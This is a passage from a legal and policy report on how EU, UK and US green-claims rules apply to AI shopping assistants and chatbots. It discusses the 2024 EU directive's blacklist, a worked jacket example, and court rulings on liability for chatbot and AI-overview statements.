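| Operator of Shein's European sites, 2025 | Italian authority fined it €1 million over vague or misleading green claims | Regulator's decision |
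| 21 airlines, November 2025 | End of offset claims about specific flights | Negotiated commitment |
| Amazon paper products | Motion to dismiss filed in July 2025 | No ruling listed |

Dawn's *European airlines agree to drop misleading climate claims* (2025) reports the Lufthansa judgment, and The Legal 500's *Green Claims Under Scrutiny Italy's New Rules On Greenwashing* (2026) reports the Shein fine. The latter also describes how Italy's Council of State annulled a decision to fine the oil company Eni €5 million in April 2024. The Italian authority had fined Eni for advertising that, in its view, extended green claims about one component to a whole diesel fuel. The Council held that a product that still pollutes may be advertised as having a lower impact than others, and that Eni had tied its claim to the component and worded it in relative terms.

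The commitments show what the authorities were prepared to argue, but a court might not have agreed with every point. The Eni judgment, which predates the 2026 rules, supports their main argument. Eni won partly because its wording was relative and specific, while "Travel Sustainable" was neither.

### The same defects in an AI answer

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a sustainable hotel in Lisbon. Hotel A has a Green Key certificate, Hotel B's owner has reported using LED lighting and no single-use plastic, and the data for Hotel C contains no environmental information. The assistant answers, "Hotel A and Hotel B are both sustainable choices, while Hotel C has no sustainability certification." This answer has all four of the faults ACM found in the badge, and it also relies on unverified self-reporting. Nobody appears to have tested how often real assistants answer this way, so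 the comparison that follows is an argument from the badge cases, not a measurement.

"Sustainable" is an absolute word for what is at best a relative benefit. An assistant is likely to repeat this problem because the traveller's question already contains the word. But an assistant can also add qualifications that don't fit on a leaf badge. It can write that Hotel A holds a Green Key certificate and that Hotel B reports two measures, which would be more informative than any of the badges that regulators removed.

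Hidden criteria are a worse problem in free text. Booking.com's formula was hard for travellers to find, but it existed, and ACM could examine the practices and object to one of them. An assistant that calls a hotel "sustainable" may have applied no threshold. It could describe Hotel B that way today but not tomorrow, or to one traveller but not another. Asking the assistant for its criteria would not help much, since it can make up a plausible list afterwards, just as Sparky produced reasons for Walmart's policy.

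An assistant can also give a hotel credit for obeying the law. Booking.com could have corrected this mistake for every property at once by deleting a legally required practice from its list or giving it no weight in the EU. An assistant would have to work out, in each answer, that a measure is compulsory in Portugal but perhaps voluntary in Brazil. A capable model may well state the rule correctly if asked, but it is less likely to check when the hotel's own page presents the measure as an achievement.

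ACM's published objections did not include self-reporting, although the move to third-party certification addresses it. Self-reporting is about as serious a problem in an AI assistant's answer as in a badge, and more serious if the answer does not mention that the information about Hotel B came from its owner.

*Sustainability certifications*, Booking.com's guide for developers at other companies that build on its data, states that the current version of the data service no longer includes hotels' self-reported practices and supplies the names of certifications instead. Developers must show each name unchanged and may not create their own rankings from the data or imply that a certificate guarantees an environmental outcome. But a general-purpose assistant can still find the self-reported practices on a hotel's public page.

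AI assistants probably also increase the unfairness to hotels without a badge. On Booking.com, a hotel with no leaf still appeared in the ordinary results, with its price and photographs. An assistant may name three hotels and leave out hundreds, which the traveller then never sees. It may also turn missing data into a negative statement, as in the sentence about Hotel C. Booking.com's guide warns developers against this. Hotel C could hold a certificate that never reached the database, in which case the assistant's statement would be false and would send business to a competitor.

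The Norwegian case shows another error that language models are especially prone to, because they have more information about materials in general than about individual products. An assistant asked about a shirt could easily write that the shirt "saved" a certain amount of water because organic cotton does so on average. Norrøna took its figures from a known index, so the authority could trace them to two old studies, but a figure that a model produces from its training may have no identifiable source.

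Mistakes in free text are also harder to find and withdraw. Everyone who opened a hotel's page on Booking.com saw the same leaves, so ACM could inspect them and the company could remove them all at once. ASOS's weekly check also works because listings stay in place until somebody samples them. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and a check of listings would never include those answers.

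More than 500,000 properties once had the withdrawn leaves, and some hotels probably still mention "Travel Sustainable Level 3" on their own websites or in old press releases. A model could have learned the phrase in training or could find it in a search. The assistant could then tell the traveller in Lisbon that a hotel "has Booking.com's top sustainability level", although the platform abolished that level in 2024.

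## Which laws apply to a green claim in an AI answer?

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has banned several kinds of green claim by description. Before that, when European authorities acted against Booking.com and Zalando, they had to argue in each case that a leaf or a flag misled people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) added the bans to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading consumers. The new rules very probably apply if a shop's own chatbot makes a false green claim about a jacket, but they may not if ChatGPT makes the same claim and nobody has paid for it. No court or authority appears to have applied the bans to an AI answer, so what follows is mostly interpretation of texts that lawmakers wrote with packaging, advertisements and websites in mind.

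### Two kinds of prohibition

The amended law, the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), covers what businesses do to promote, sell or supply products to consumers. Articles 6 and 7 prohibit misleading statements and omissions, which are assessed case by case. An authority must show that the practice would probably lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A true statement can be misleading if its overall presentation deceives. The authority can judge what the average consumer would think without commissioning a survey, as the European Commission notes in its guidance on the new rules.

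Annex I, usually called the blacklist, prohibits certain practices in all circumstances. The authority only has to show that the business did what an entry on the list describes, regardless of the effect on shoppers.

The 2024 directive added to both parts. Article 6 now lists environmental characteristics, durability and recyclability among the product features that a business must not mislead people about. It also covers promises about the future, so if a shop's AI assistant writes that the jacket's maker "will be climate neutral by 2035", the claim needs a detailed public plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check progress regularly. The new blacklist entries matter most for AI answers.

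Two provisions in the European Union's original 2005 text are important for software that makes things up. The first requires that courts or authorities be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. The second lets them demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the business can't supply it. If a shop's software invents a certificate, the shop therefore cannot defend itself by saying the error was unintentional.

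### The definitions

An "environmental claim" is a voluntary message, made "in the context of a commercial communication", that states or implies that a product or company has a positive or zero impact on the environment, is less damaging than others, or has improved its impact over time. The message can take any form, including pictures, symbols, and brand or product names.

A "generic environmental claim" is a written or spoken environmental claim that does not appear on a sustainability label *and* whose specification "is not provided in clear and prominent terms" on the same medium. The European Commission's guidance gives this definition correctly in one answer but replaces "and" with "or" in another. With "or", every claim outside a label would be generic, however clearly the seller explained it, including "eco-friendly: 30% of the polyester is recycled". The directive uses "and", and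 its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirm that a clearly explained claim is not generic.

A "sustainability label" is a voluntary trust mark, quality mark or equivalent that promotes a product, process or business on the basis of its environmental or social characteristics. Labels that the law requires, such as the EU energy label, do not count.

A "certification scheme" needs third-party verification, public terms and a corresponding label. It must also meet four conditions:

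- It is open to all willing and able businesses on fair terms.
- Its owner develops the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders.
- It has procedures for non-compliance, including withdrawing or suspending the label.
- A third party independent of both the scheme's owner and the business monitors compliance.

The last definition, "recognised excellent environmental performance", determines who may still use words like "eco-friendly" without explaining them. A product can qualify by meeting the requirements of the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised national Type I label, such as Blue Angel, or by reaching the top level under another EU law, such as energy class A. The Commission's examples don't include GOTS. If GOTS doesn't qualify, an assistant that reads a shirt's genuine GOTS certificate and calls the shirt "eco-friendly" without explanation has replaced a true claim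 with a banned one.

### What the blacklist bans

Point 2a of the blacklist bans sustainability labels unless they are based on a certification scheme or come from a public authority. The European Commission's preliminary view is that only EU public authorities count, so a label from an American government agency would need a certification scheme.

Under point 4a, a business may not make a generic environmental claim unless it can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to that claim. The examples in the recitals include "green", "climate friendly" and "biodegradable". The performance must cover the whole claim, so an EU Ecolabel does not justify "biodegradable" if the criteria for that kind of product don't deal with biodegradability. Environmental performance alone cannot justify "sustainable", "responsible" or "conscious", because these words also imply social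 benefits. An assistant that calls a hotel "sustainable" only because the hotel holds the EU Ecolabel would break this rule, but "eco-friendly" would be acceptable.

Point 4b covers claims about an entire product or business that are true of only part of it. The European Union's example is a product marketed as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. This is the closest match in the law to what this report calls an inflated claim.

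Point 4c bans claims that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive climate impact if they rely on offsetting, which usually means paying for emission cuts or tree planting elsewhere. A seller may still advertise a real reduction in the product's own life-cycle emissions, or mention that it funds a climate project. The ban covers claims about products, not whole companies, so it would not apply to the dog food listing's claim that the manufacturer is "carbon negative". That claim could still fall under point 4b or Article 6, because the calculation left out the supply chain.

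Another new entry, point 10a, bans sellers from presenting a legal requirement for all products in a category as a distinctive feature of their own. It generalizes one of ACM's complaints about Booking.com's badge.

Credentials invented by a chatbot fit two of the original entries better than any of the new ones. Point 2 bans displaying a trust mark or quality mark "without having obtained the necessary authorisation". Point 4 bans claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a product when it has not, or making the claim without complying with the terms of the approval. Both have been in EU law since 2005. Point 2a, one of the new entries, covers labels with no proper scheme behind them, so it fits poorly when an assistant attaches a real label such as GOTS to a jacket that isn't certified.

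### The jacket, sentence by sentence

The example jacket is made of 30% recycled and 70% new polyester and has no certification, and its seller calls it "eco-conscious". Suppose the answers come from a shop's own assistant, so they are clearly part of the shop's marketing.

| What the assistant writes or shows | Most relevant rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "This jacket is GOTS-certified." | False claim of approval (point 4) | Outright ban |
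| "This jacket is made of recycled polyester." | Whole-product claim that is true of a part (point 4b) | Outright ban |
| "This is an eco-conscious jacket." | Generic claim (point 4a) | Outright ban |
| "The seller describes the jacket as eco-conscious." | Point 4a or Article 6 | Unsettled |
| A green leaf with the words "sustainable choice" | Label without a scheme (point 2a) | Outright ban if shoppers would see a trust mark |
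| "This jacket is carbon neutral because its maker pays for tree planting." | Offsetting (point 4c) | Outright ban |
| "The jacket is 30% recycled polyester and 70% new. It has no certification." | Articles 6 and 7 | Lawful if the shop can prove the figures |

The GOTS sentence is the clearest case. Point 4 covers claims of approval in any form, so it would apply even if the shop's lawyer could show that typing "GOTS" is not "displaying" a mark under point 2. If the assistant writes only "certified" without naming a certifier, point 4 is less certain, because it refers to approval by a body, though the word implies that one exists. Even if a court decided that point 4 did not apply, the statement would be false under Article 6, and a shopper who had asked for a certified jacket could easily show that it affected the purchase.

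Point 4b covers the recycled polyester sentence if 30% of the fabric counts as "a certain aspect of the product". The directive's example separates packaging from contents, whereas the jacket mixes recycled and new fibre throughout. But the shopper gets the same false impression, so point 4b very probably applies, and Article 6 would apply if point 4b didn't.

"Eco-conscious" would stop being generic if the assistant clearly explained it in the same medium. The recitals treat an "online selling interface" as one medium, so a shop could argue that stating the 30% recycled polyester on its product page is enough, even if the chat window omits it. That argument is weak because the European Commission expects the explanation to be next to the claim or part of it, particularly on a phone where the chat covers the page. "Eco-conscious, with 30% recycled polyester" avoids the outright ban, but an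 authority could still find it misleading for a jacket made mostly from new plastic.

The hardest case is an answer that attributes the claim to the seller. "The seller describes the jacket as eco-conscious" reports a fact, and a careful reader will take it as less than an endorsement. But the definition covers any message that "states or implies" a benefit, and a shop can hardly escape responsibility for its own claim by quoting itself. A marketplace that quotes an independent seller has a better argument, and would have a much better one if the assistant added "but gives no evidence for this", because that would warn the shopper.

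From 27 September, the new rules also covered packaging and products already on the shelves. There was no transition period, although authorities may take account of a trader's reasonable efforts to comply. An assistant that now repeats "climate neutral" from a 2024 product page is making a new statement under the new rules, so the age of the listing is no excuse.

### Is a chatbot's answer a commercial communication?

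Laws on green claims almost certainly apply to the answers of a shop's own assistant, because it exists to help sell the shop's goods. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that a German appeal court has already attributed a company's chatbot answers to the company.

One question about a general-purpose assistant is whether its provider is a "trader", meaning anyone acting for business purposes or on behalf of someone who is. Under the Commission's 2016 guidance, as summarised by Osborne Clarke (2016), an online platform may be a trader if it charges commission on transactions, sells services, or earns money from targeted advertising. The Commission replaced that guidance in 2021, but the new version also applies the directive to platforms, according to Wiggin (2022). The companies behind the main chatbots would struggle to deny that they are traders.

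The other question is whether the answer about the jacket is a "commercial practice", which is the conduct the law regulates. A commercial practice must be "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product to consumers". The definition of "product" now includes digital services, so the chatbot is itself a product, and an answer is arguably part of supplying it.

Italy has used unfair-practices law against chatbots. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed investigations into DeepSeek, Mistral and the chatbot service Nova AI over poor warnings about hallucinations (false or misleading output). The authority treated a consumer's choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even if the service is free, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The companies agreed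 to display permanent warnings in Italian, and the authority made no finding of infringement.

Italy's communications regulator disagreed with the competition authority about which law applied. The regulator regarded the chatbots as intermediary services under the EU's Digital Services Act, which it enforces. The competition authority replied that the act leaves consumer protection law intact in any case (Cordone, 2026, *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

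These cases show that at least one authority considers chatbot providers to be traders. However, they concerned what the companies told users about their own chatbots, so they do not show that every answer about another company's jacket is a commercial practice. The remedy would also do little for shoppers, because DeepSeek agreed to put an extra warning only inside answers on medical, legal and financial topics. An answer about a "certified" jacket gets just the general notice below the chat box.

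Even if an answer is a commercial practice, points 4a and 4b apply only if it contains an "environmental claim", which must be made in a commercial communication. The 2024 directive does not define "commercial communication", but for one unrelated ban, its recitals include communications "designed to promote, directly or indirectly, the goods". The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 uses a similar test and excludes material about a company that someone else has compiled independently, particularly without payment. That definition does not automatically apply in consumer law, but a court would probably consider it.

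### Unpaid answers, advertising and commission

OpenAI presents ChatGPT's product results as independent in almost exactly this sense. Its help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* describes them as "selected independently by ChatGPT", uninfluenced by partnerships and separate from advertisements. If that is accurate, an unpaid answer is more like a magazine's product test than an advertisement, and such a test can be badly wrong about a product without promoting it.

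A ChatGPT shopping result can include pictures, product details and links to places to buy. Merchants supply some of the text because they want to sell their products. A court could reasonably see such a result as promotion, especially when the assistant repeats a merchant's slogan without naming the source. The rules on environmental claims probably don't cover an ordinary conversation about whether recycled polyester is better than new polyester. They are much more likely to cover a row of jackets with prices and links, but whether they do is still unsettled.

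An advertisement for a "climate neutral" jacket beside an AI answer is clearly a commercial communication, and the advertiser must comply with the new rules. According to OpenAI's *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT*, the company planned in May 2026 to extend its advertising pilot to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, none of which is in the EU. Advertising income helps to show that the provider is a trader, but it does not turn every answer into an advertisement, just as a newspaper's articles don't become advertisements because the paper carries some. The position would be different if advertisers could pay to influence the answer itself, and the provider would then probably also break the blacklist's rule against undisclosed paid promotion in editorial content.

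A commission gives the provider a direct interest in the sale. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee for them. The company said the fee did not affect which products appeared, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). In March 2026 it shifted its focus back to helping people find products, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery*. Where a provider does earn money from a sale, an authority would have a good argument that recommending the product is promotion, even if the ranking is neutral.

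The 2005 rules may cover more chatbot answers than the 2024 ones. Points 2 and 4 and Article 6's ban on false information do not use the term "environmental claim", so an authority needs to show only that there is a trader and a commercial practice. It could therefore pursue a chatbot provider over an invented GOTS certificate, but not over the same chatbot's unexplained use of "eco-conscious". But if a court held that an unpaid answer was not a commercial practice, neither set of rules would apply.

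If the jacket's listing or product feed describes it as "eco-conscious" to EU consumers without explaining the term, the seller is making the banned claim, whatever the legal status of the assistant's answer. OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, which the company updated two days after the EU rules began to apply, require merchants to comply with all applicable laws. So the directive should gradually remove some of the claims that assistants relay, though it can't remove claims that a model invents.

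### Assistants that compare products

One new provision, Article 7(7), seems to fit AI shopping closely, although it doesn't mention it. It applies when a trader "provides a service which compares products" and gives consumers information about the products' environmental characteristics. The trader must explain the method of comparison, identify the products it compared and their suppliers, and describe how it keeps the information up to date. Leaving this out is a misleading omission if doing so is likely to affect a purchase.

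The provision does not require the trader to sell any of the products, which is some evidence that lawmakers did not mean to regulate only shops. A general-purpose assistant that answers "which of these two detergents does less harm?" could be such a service.

The European Commission interprets the rule as requiring an explanation that the average consumer can fully understand. Compliance would be awkward because a language model may have no fixed method to publish, whereas a traditional comparison site can publish its formula. The straightforward solution would be to have the assistant use a fixed method, such as comparing named certifications and the share of recycled material from dated sources, and decline when the data are missing.

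### Penalties and enforcement so far

Each EU country sets its own penalties. In coordinated actions against widespread cross-border infringements, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover, or at least €2 million if turnover information is unavailable, according to EU Monitor and legalblog.ie's *Unfair Practices [EU]*. Countries may set a higher maximum, and authorities may impose fines below it. Harmed consumers also have a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

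In some countries, companies may face a greater threat from competitors than from regulators. CMS's *Lawfulness of AI-assisted advertising under the German Unfair Competition Act* explains that a company whose chatbot gives misleading information in Germany risks claims from competitors and consumer associations, including claims for an injunction and compensation. A rival outdoor brand has a reason to check a competitor's claims and knows enough to notice that its jacket can't be GOTS-certified.

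A directive tells governments to change their national law and does not by itself impose duties on companies. Governments had until 27 March 2026 to make those changes. In June the European Commission said this process was ongoing, so the new bans may have taken effect later in some countries. The older rules on false approval and misleading statements apply in the meantime. By early December, a little over two months after the start date, no authority appeared to have announced a decision about an AI answer under the new bans.

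A companion law, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by making companies have explicit environmental claims verified before using them. The Commission proposed it in March 2023 but announced in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal. Negotiations stopped, and the law firm Lewis Silkin declared it dead in 2026. For AI answers, the main loss is the body of checked claims that advance verification would have produced and an assistant could have consulted. The present rules mostly work after a misleading claim has appeared.

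### Britain

Britain relies on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices have applied since 6 April 2025, according to the CMA's *Unfair commercial practices*. Britain has not adopted the EU's new bans, but the act's own list of banned practices retains the older entries on unauthorised quality marks and false claims of approval. "This jacket is GOTS-certified", if false, would therefore be banned outright in Britain too. "Eco-conscious" and "made of recycled polyester" would need case-by-case assessment of whether they mislead the average consumer and affect a purchase.

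The Green Claims Code is the guidance for that assessment. Under the code, businesses should make claims that are truthful, clear and supported by evidence, include important information, compare products fairly and consider the whole life cycle. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but a company that ignores it is likely to have trouble under the act. The jacket's "eco-conscious" is not clear enough to meet the code, and the sentence about recycled polyester leaves out the 70% that matters most.

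British law may be easier to apply to a general-purpose assistant than EU law. Its definition of a commercial practice expressly includes a trader's promotion of another trader's product, so an authority need not show that the chatbot's provider sells jackets. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices guidance* describes commercial practices as including anything traders do that could affect consumers and their decisions. An unpaid answer must still relate to promotion or supply, so a provider could still argue that it was giving independent advice. But that argument would be harder to make than in the EU if the provider shows products with links to buy them.

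The CMA also has much stronger powers than when it investigated ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda. It can now decide without going to court whether a company has broken consumer law, and can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Advertisements in ChatGPT must also follow the British advertising code, which requires that readers can recognise them as advertising. Browne Jacobson's *Advertising in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI matches advertisements to the context and intent of the conversation. A shopper who asks about environmentally friendly jackets could therefore see advertisements chosen for that question, and would already be inclined to act on any green claims in them.

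### The United States

The main federal rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC, like EU authorities, does not have to prove intent. US federal law has no blacklist of green claims. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5 alone, whereas false "Made in USA" labels can bring civil penalties.

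The FTC's Green Guides explain how it applies section 5 to environmental marketing. They are not binding. They date from 2012, and although the FTC began a review in December 2022, it does not appear to have issued a new version. They still cover the jacket fairly well. Under the guides, sellers should avoid unqualified general claims such as "eco-friendly", and a false claim of third-party certification is deceptive. Sellers should also state the recycled share unless essentially the whole product is recycled, so a jacket made with 30% recycled polyester should be described that way and not just as "recycled polyester".

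The biggest difference from EU law is in the rules on offsets. The Green Guides allow claims based on offsets if the seller has sound evidence for the emission cuts and discloses any long delay before they occur. A seller could lawfully call a jacket "carbon neutral" because of offsets in Chicago, but not in Paris. The guides also give no specific advice on "sustainable", a word AI assistants often use, so only the general test for deception applies to it.

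State laws cover some of what federal law does not. California prohibits misleading environmental marketing claims and lets a company defend itself by showing that it followed the federal Green Guides, which gives the guides more legal weight there than they have under federal law. Unlike section 5, many state consumer laws also let buyers sue, as in the class action over Amazon's leaf badge.

The legal status of an unpaid answer from a general-purpose assistant is as uncertain in the United States as in Europe, though partly for a different reason. American constitutional law protects advertising less than other speech. A provider would probably argue that independent product advice is not advertising, while a regulator or buyer would point to the links, fees and merchant data as evidence that it is. No American court appears to have decided this question for a green claim.

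## Who is liable when the model makes the claim?

Laws on green claims bind businesses, so a court that hears a complaint about a chatbot's false answer must first decide whose statement it was. It could be attributed to the business that offers the chatbot to customers (the deployer), the company that built the model, or the seller of the product. Courts and tribunals in Germany, Canada and the United States have begun to answer this question, but none of the rulings described here concerns an environmental claim. The closest involves two cosmetic doctors whose chatbot credited them with a qualification they did not have.

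### Two doctors and an invented title

Aesthetify, a company in the German town of Recklinghausen, offers minor cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". A German doctor becomes a specialist by completing recognised further training and passing an examination, and neither man had done this. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether Rick and Nick were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered to book an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which are not specialist titles.

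Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer association, sent Aesthetify a warning letter a week later, and the company switched the chatbot off at once. It then had the software changed to give neutral answers to questions about specialists and added a filter that blocked the word. The company admitted the mistake, but it would not sign an undertaking with a penalty for repetition or pay the association's costs of €260. The association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on every point. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three statements and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach.

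Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human had decided on any particular answer. The company said it could not have foreseen the error, because an outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's web pages, which contained no false statements about the directors. It also argued that the answers could not have influenced anyone, since people know that chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles.

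The judges rejected all of this. They held that a business can act through a machine, and cited a 2021 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, on software that assembled contracts from a user's entries. In that case, too, no human decided on the individual contract. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its site and could control how it communicated. The company had shown that control by stopping the false answers without difficulty once somebody complained.

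Härting explains that the rules on when a business must prevent other people's infringements did not apply, because the chatbot was Aesthetify's own tool and not a "third party". The company therefore could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost under those rules too. Patients want to know whether a cosmetic doctor is a specialist, and the company had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff, so it should have expected the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot would answer it correctly.

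The judges rejected the argument that everyone distrusts chatbots, saying that no such general experience exists. They thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they see machines as less prone to error than people. They cited no survey for this, but pointed out that a company that expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed it.

The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with a slanted question. It considered the questions about Rick and Nick neutral, and by that standard "Is this jacket GOTS-certified?" is neutral too. But if a shopper argues for several rounds that a brand is sustainable until the assistant's answer changes to match, that might not count as neutral.

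The judgment was not final in June 2026. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions of attribution are new, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, expects the higher court to take up the question, but there seems to be no public confirmation that Aesthetify appealed.

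### How close is a doctor's title to a certificate?

A specialist title, like a product certification, represents an independent check that the buyer cannot make by looking at the doctor or the jacket. Aesthetify's chatbot made both of the mistakes that a shopping assistant could make. It gave the doctors a real title they did not hold, which is like calling the example jacket GOTS-certified, and it made up titles that nobody awards, which is like calling the jacket "certified eco-friendly". If the company's account of its data is right, the chatbot invented these claims rather than repeating them from a bad source.

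The differences between the Aesthetify case and a shop's mostly favor the shop. The judges applied especially strict standards because the case concerned health. Aesthetify's chatbot only had to be right about a small staff, whereas a large retailer's assistant answers questions about a huge range of products from other companies. Aesthetify could also solve its problem by blocking one word, but a shop that blocked "certified" would suppress true claims of certification as well as false ones.

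A retailer could therefore argue more convincingly than Aesthetify that it had no reasonable way to prevent the error. But that argument would help only against the court's fallback reasoning, which concerns foresight and precautions. Under the main reasoning, the AI's answer counts as the shop's own statement, and the shop's precautions are irrelevant to the injunction. If the Federal Court of Justice rejected the main reasoning but kept the fallback, the size of a shop's catalogue would matter.

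A false certification is easier to challenge in one respect. Under the EU's blacklist, a shop whose assistant invented a GOTS certificate could not defend itself by disputing whether the claim affected anyone's decision, as Aesthetify could with the titles.

In *Liability for AI*, Eckert (2026) says Swiss courts would probably reach a similar result under their own unfair competition law. Eckert also suggests the principle could extend to contract law, so that a false statement about a product might support a warranty claim or damages as well as an injunction.

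### Canada and Britain

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian passenger won money over a chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline refused the refund because another page of its site, which the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel.

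The tribunal noted that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$812, including interest and fees.

The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. But the case is useful to buyers because it shows how to recover a loss, whereas the German association obtained only an order to stop. Someone who paid an extra $20 for a jacket because the shop's AI assistant called it certified could make the same argument, with a saved copy of the conversation and evidence that they relied on the claim. Few people would go to that trouble for $20, which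 is one reason regulators and consumer associations matter more in practice.

The British regulator has taken the same position on deployers in general terms. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says businesses are responsible for what an AI agent does "in the same way" as for an employee's actions, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. It says businesses should test agents before using them, have people check the output regularly, and correct problems quickly.

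The guidance is the regulator's reading of the law, not a ruling, and it does not mention environmental claims. It does cover agents that recommend products, and gives the example of a service that uses an AI agent to find the cheapest deals. The CMA expects such a service to give accurate results and to state clearly how much of the market it has searched and what data it used. An assistant that compares the environmental credentials of jackets would be a similar service.

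### Are AI overviews Google's own words?

The harder cases involve companies that do not sell the product. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an injunction against Google over its AI overviews (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and a related company had complained about the overview shown for searches that combined the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested this combination. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies.

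The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. Ordinary search results list links and short extracts, but the overview reworded its findings, arranged them under its own headings and added advice. It also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. One cited source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers. The court attributed the results to Google because only Google could influence the system and its algorithms.

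Google could not rely on the hosting defence either. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores information for its users is generally not liable for illegal content if it acts quickly once it learns that the content is illegal. The court held that Google was doing more than hosting when it generated new text. It also refused to apply the leniency that German courts show to ordinary search engines. The Federal Court of Justice had justified that leniency on the grounds that nobody could use the internet without search engines and that a search company cannot investigate every page it lists. The Munich judges observed that people can manage without AI overviews, and that Google can at least compare an overview with the pages behind it.

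PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports another of the court's reasons. If Google were not responsible for a claim that appears on none of the linked pages, the injured company would have nobody to sue, because the owners of those pages never made the claim. The same reasoning would apply to an invented credential.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and check. The court compared overviews with newspaper headlines, for which publishers are liable even though readers could read the article. An overview is complete in itself, and nothing in this one indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would lose much of their purpose if users had to read all the linked pages.

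Google disagrees with the ruling. It told The Decoder that the great majority of overviews are accurate and that people can verify them (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that the company later announced it planned to appeal and described the case as one of "specific and narrow errors". By early December there was no report of a decision on appeal.

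### A Berlin court disagrees

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), took the opposite view in a case about products. A perfume distributor claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition because AI overviews and Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of search, named cheap imitations of its branded perfumes when people asked for them.

The Berlin judges regarded the AI overviews as a new format for search results. In their view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the software summarises what other people have published, and does not take the text for the search company's own message. They also found that the company did not steer the content, which depended on what third parties had put online. Trade mark law requires the defendant to use the mark in its own commercial communication, so the trade mark claim failed, even though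 advertisements for imitation perfumes appeared above some of the overviews.

The unfair competition claim also failed. A perfume distributor and a search company do not compete with each other, and the search company had not acted to promote the imitations. It received no payment for the links in the AI texts, had no contract with the sellers for those links and took no share of the sales, so any boost to the sellers was only a side effect.

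The two courts disagree about how users see an AI overview, but the facts of the cases also differed. The Munich overview contained claims that were on none of the linked pages, whereas the Berlin texts, as the judges described them, summarised comparisons that were on other websites. A later court could reconcile the rulings by treating an invented credential as the search company's own statement and a relayed claim as the website's. The Berlin court did not draw this distinction in its reasoning, and both rulings are first-instance decisions in interim proceedings.

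Two German rulings from September 2025 take a middle position. In one, a Hamburg court ordered Google to stop showing an overview that had invented harsh customer criticism of a company. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), the court attributed the overview directly to Google but did not hold it liable for every error. Google had to act once the company specifically showed that the claim was false, and Google had ignored the company's request. The Munich judges also considered whether a duty to check might begin only after a warning, but they did not need to decide because the publishers had warned Google.

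A Frankfurt court rejected an application by a group of doctors over an AI overview on penis enlargement because the summary, read as a whole, was "ultimately not false", according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The judges still thought that a false overview could amount to unfair obstruction of other businesses. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that this would let companies use antitrust law against false AI texts. Such a claim depends on Google's dominance in search, so it would probably fail against a smaller provider.

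### Does section 230 protect generated text?

American internet companies have stronger legal protection than European ones. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". A marketplace is therefore not normally liable for a false statement that an independent seller put in a listing, even after a complaint.

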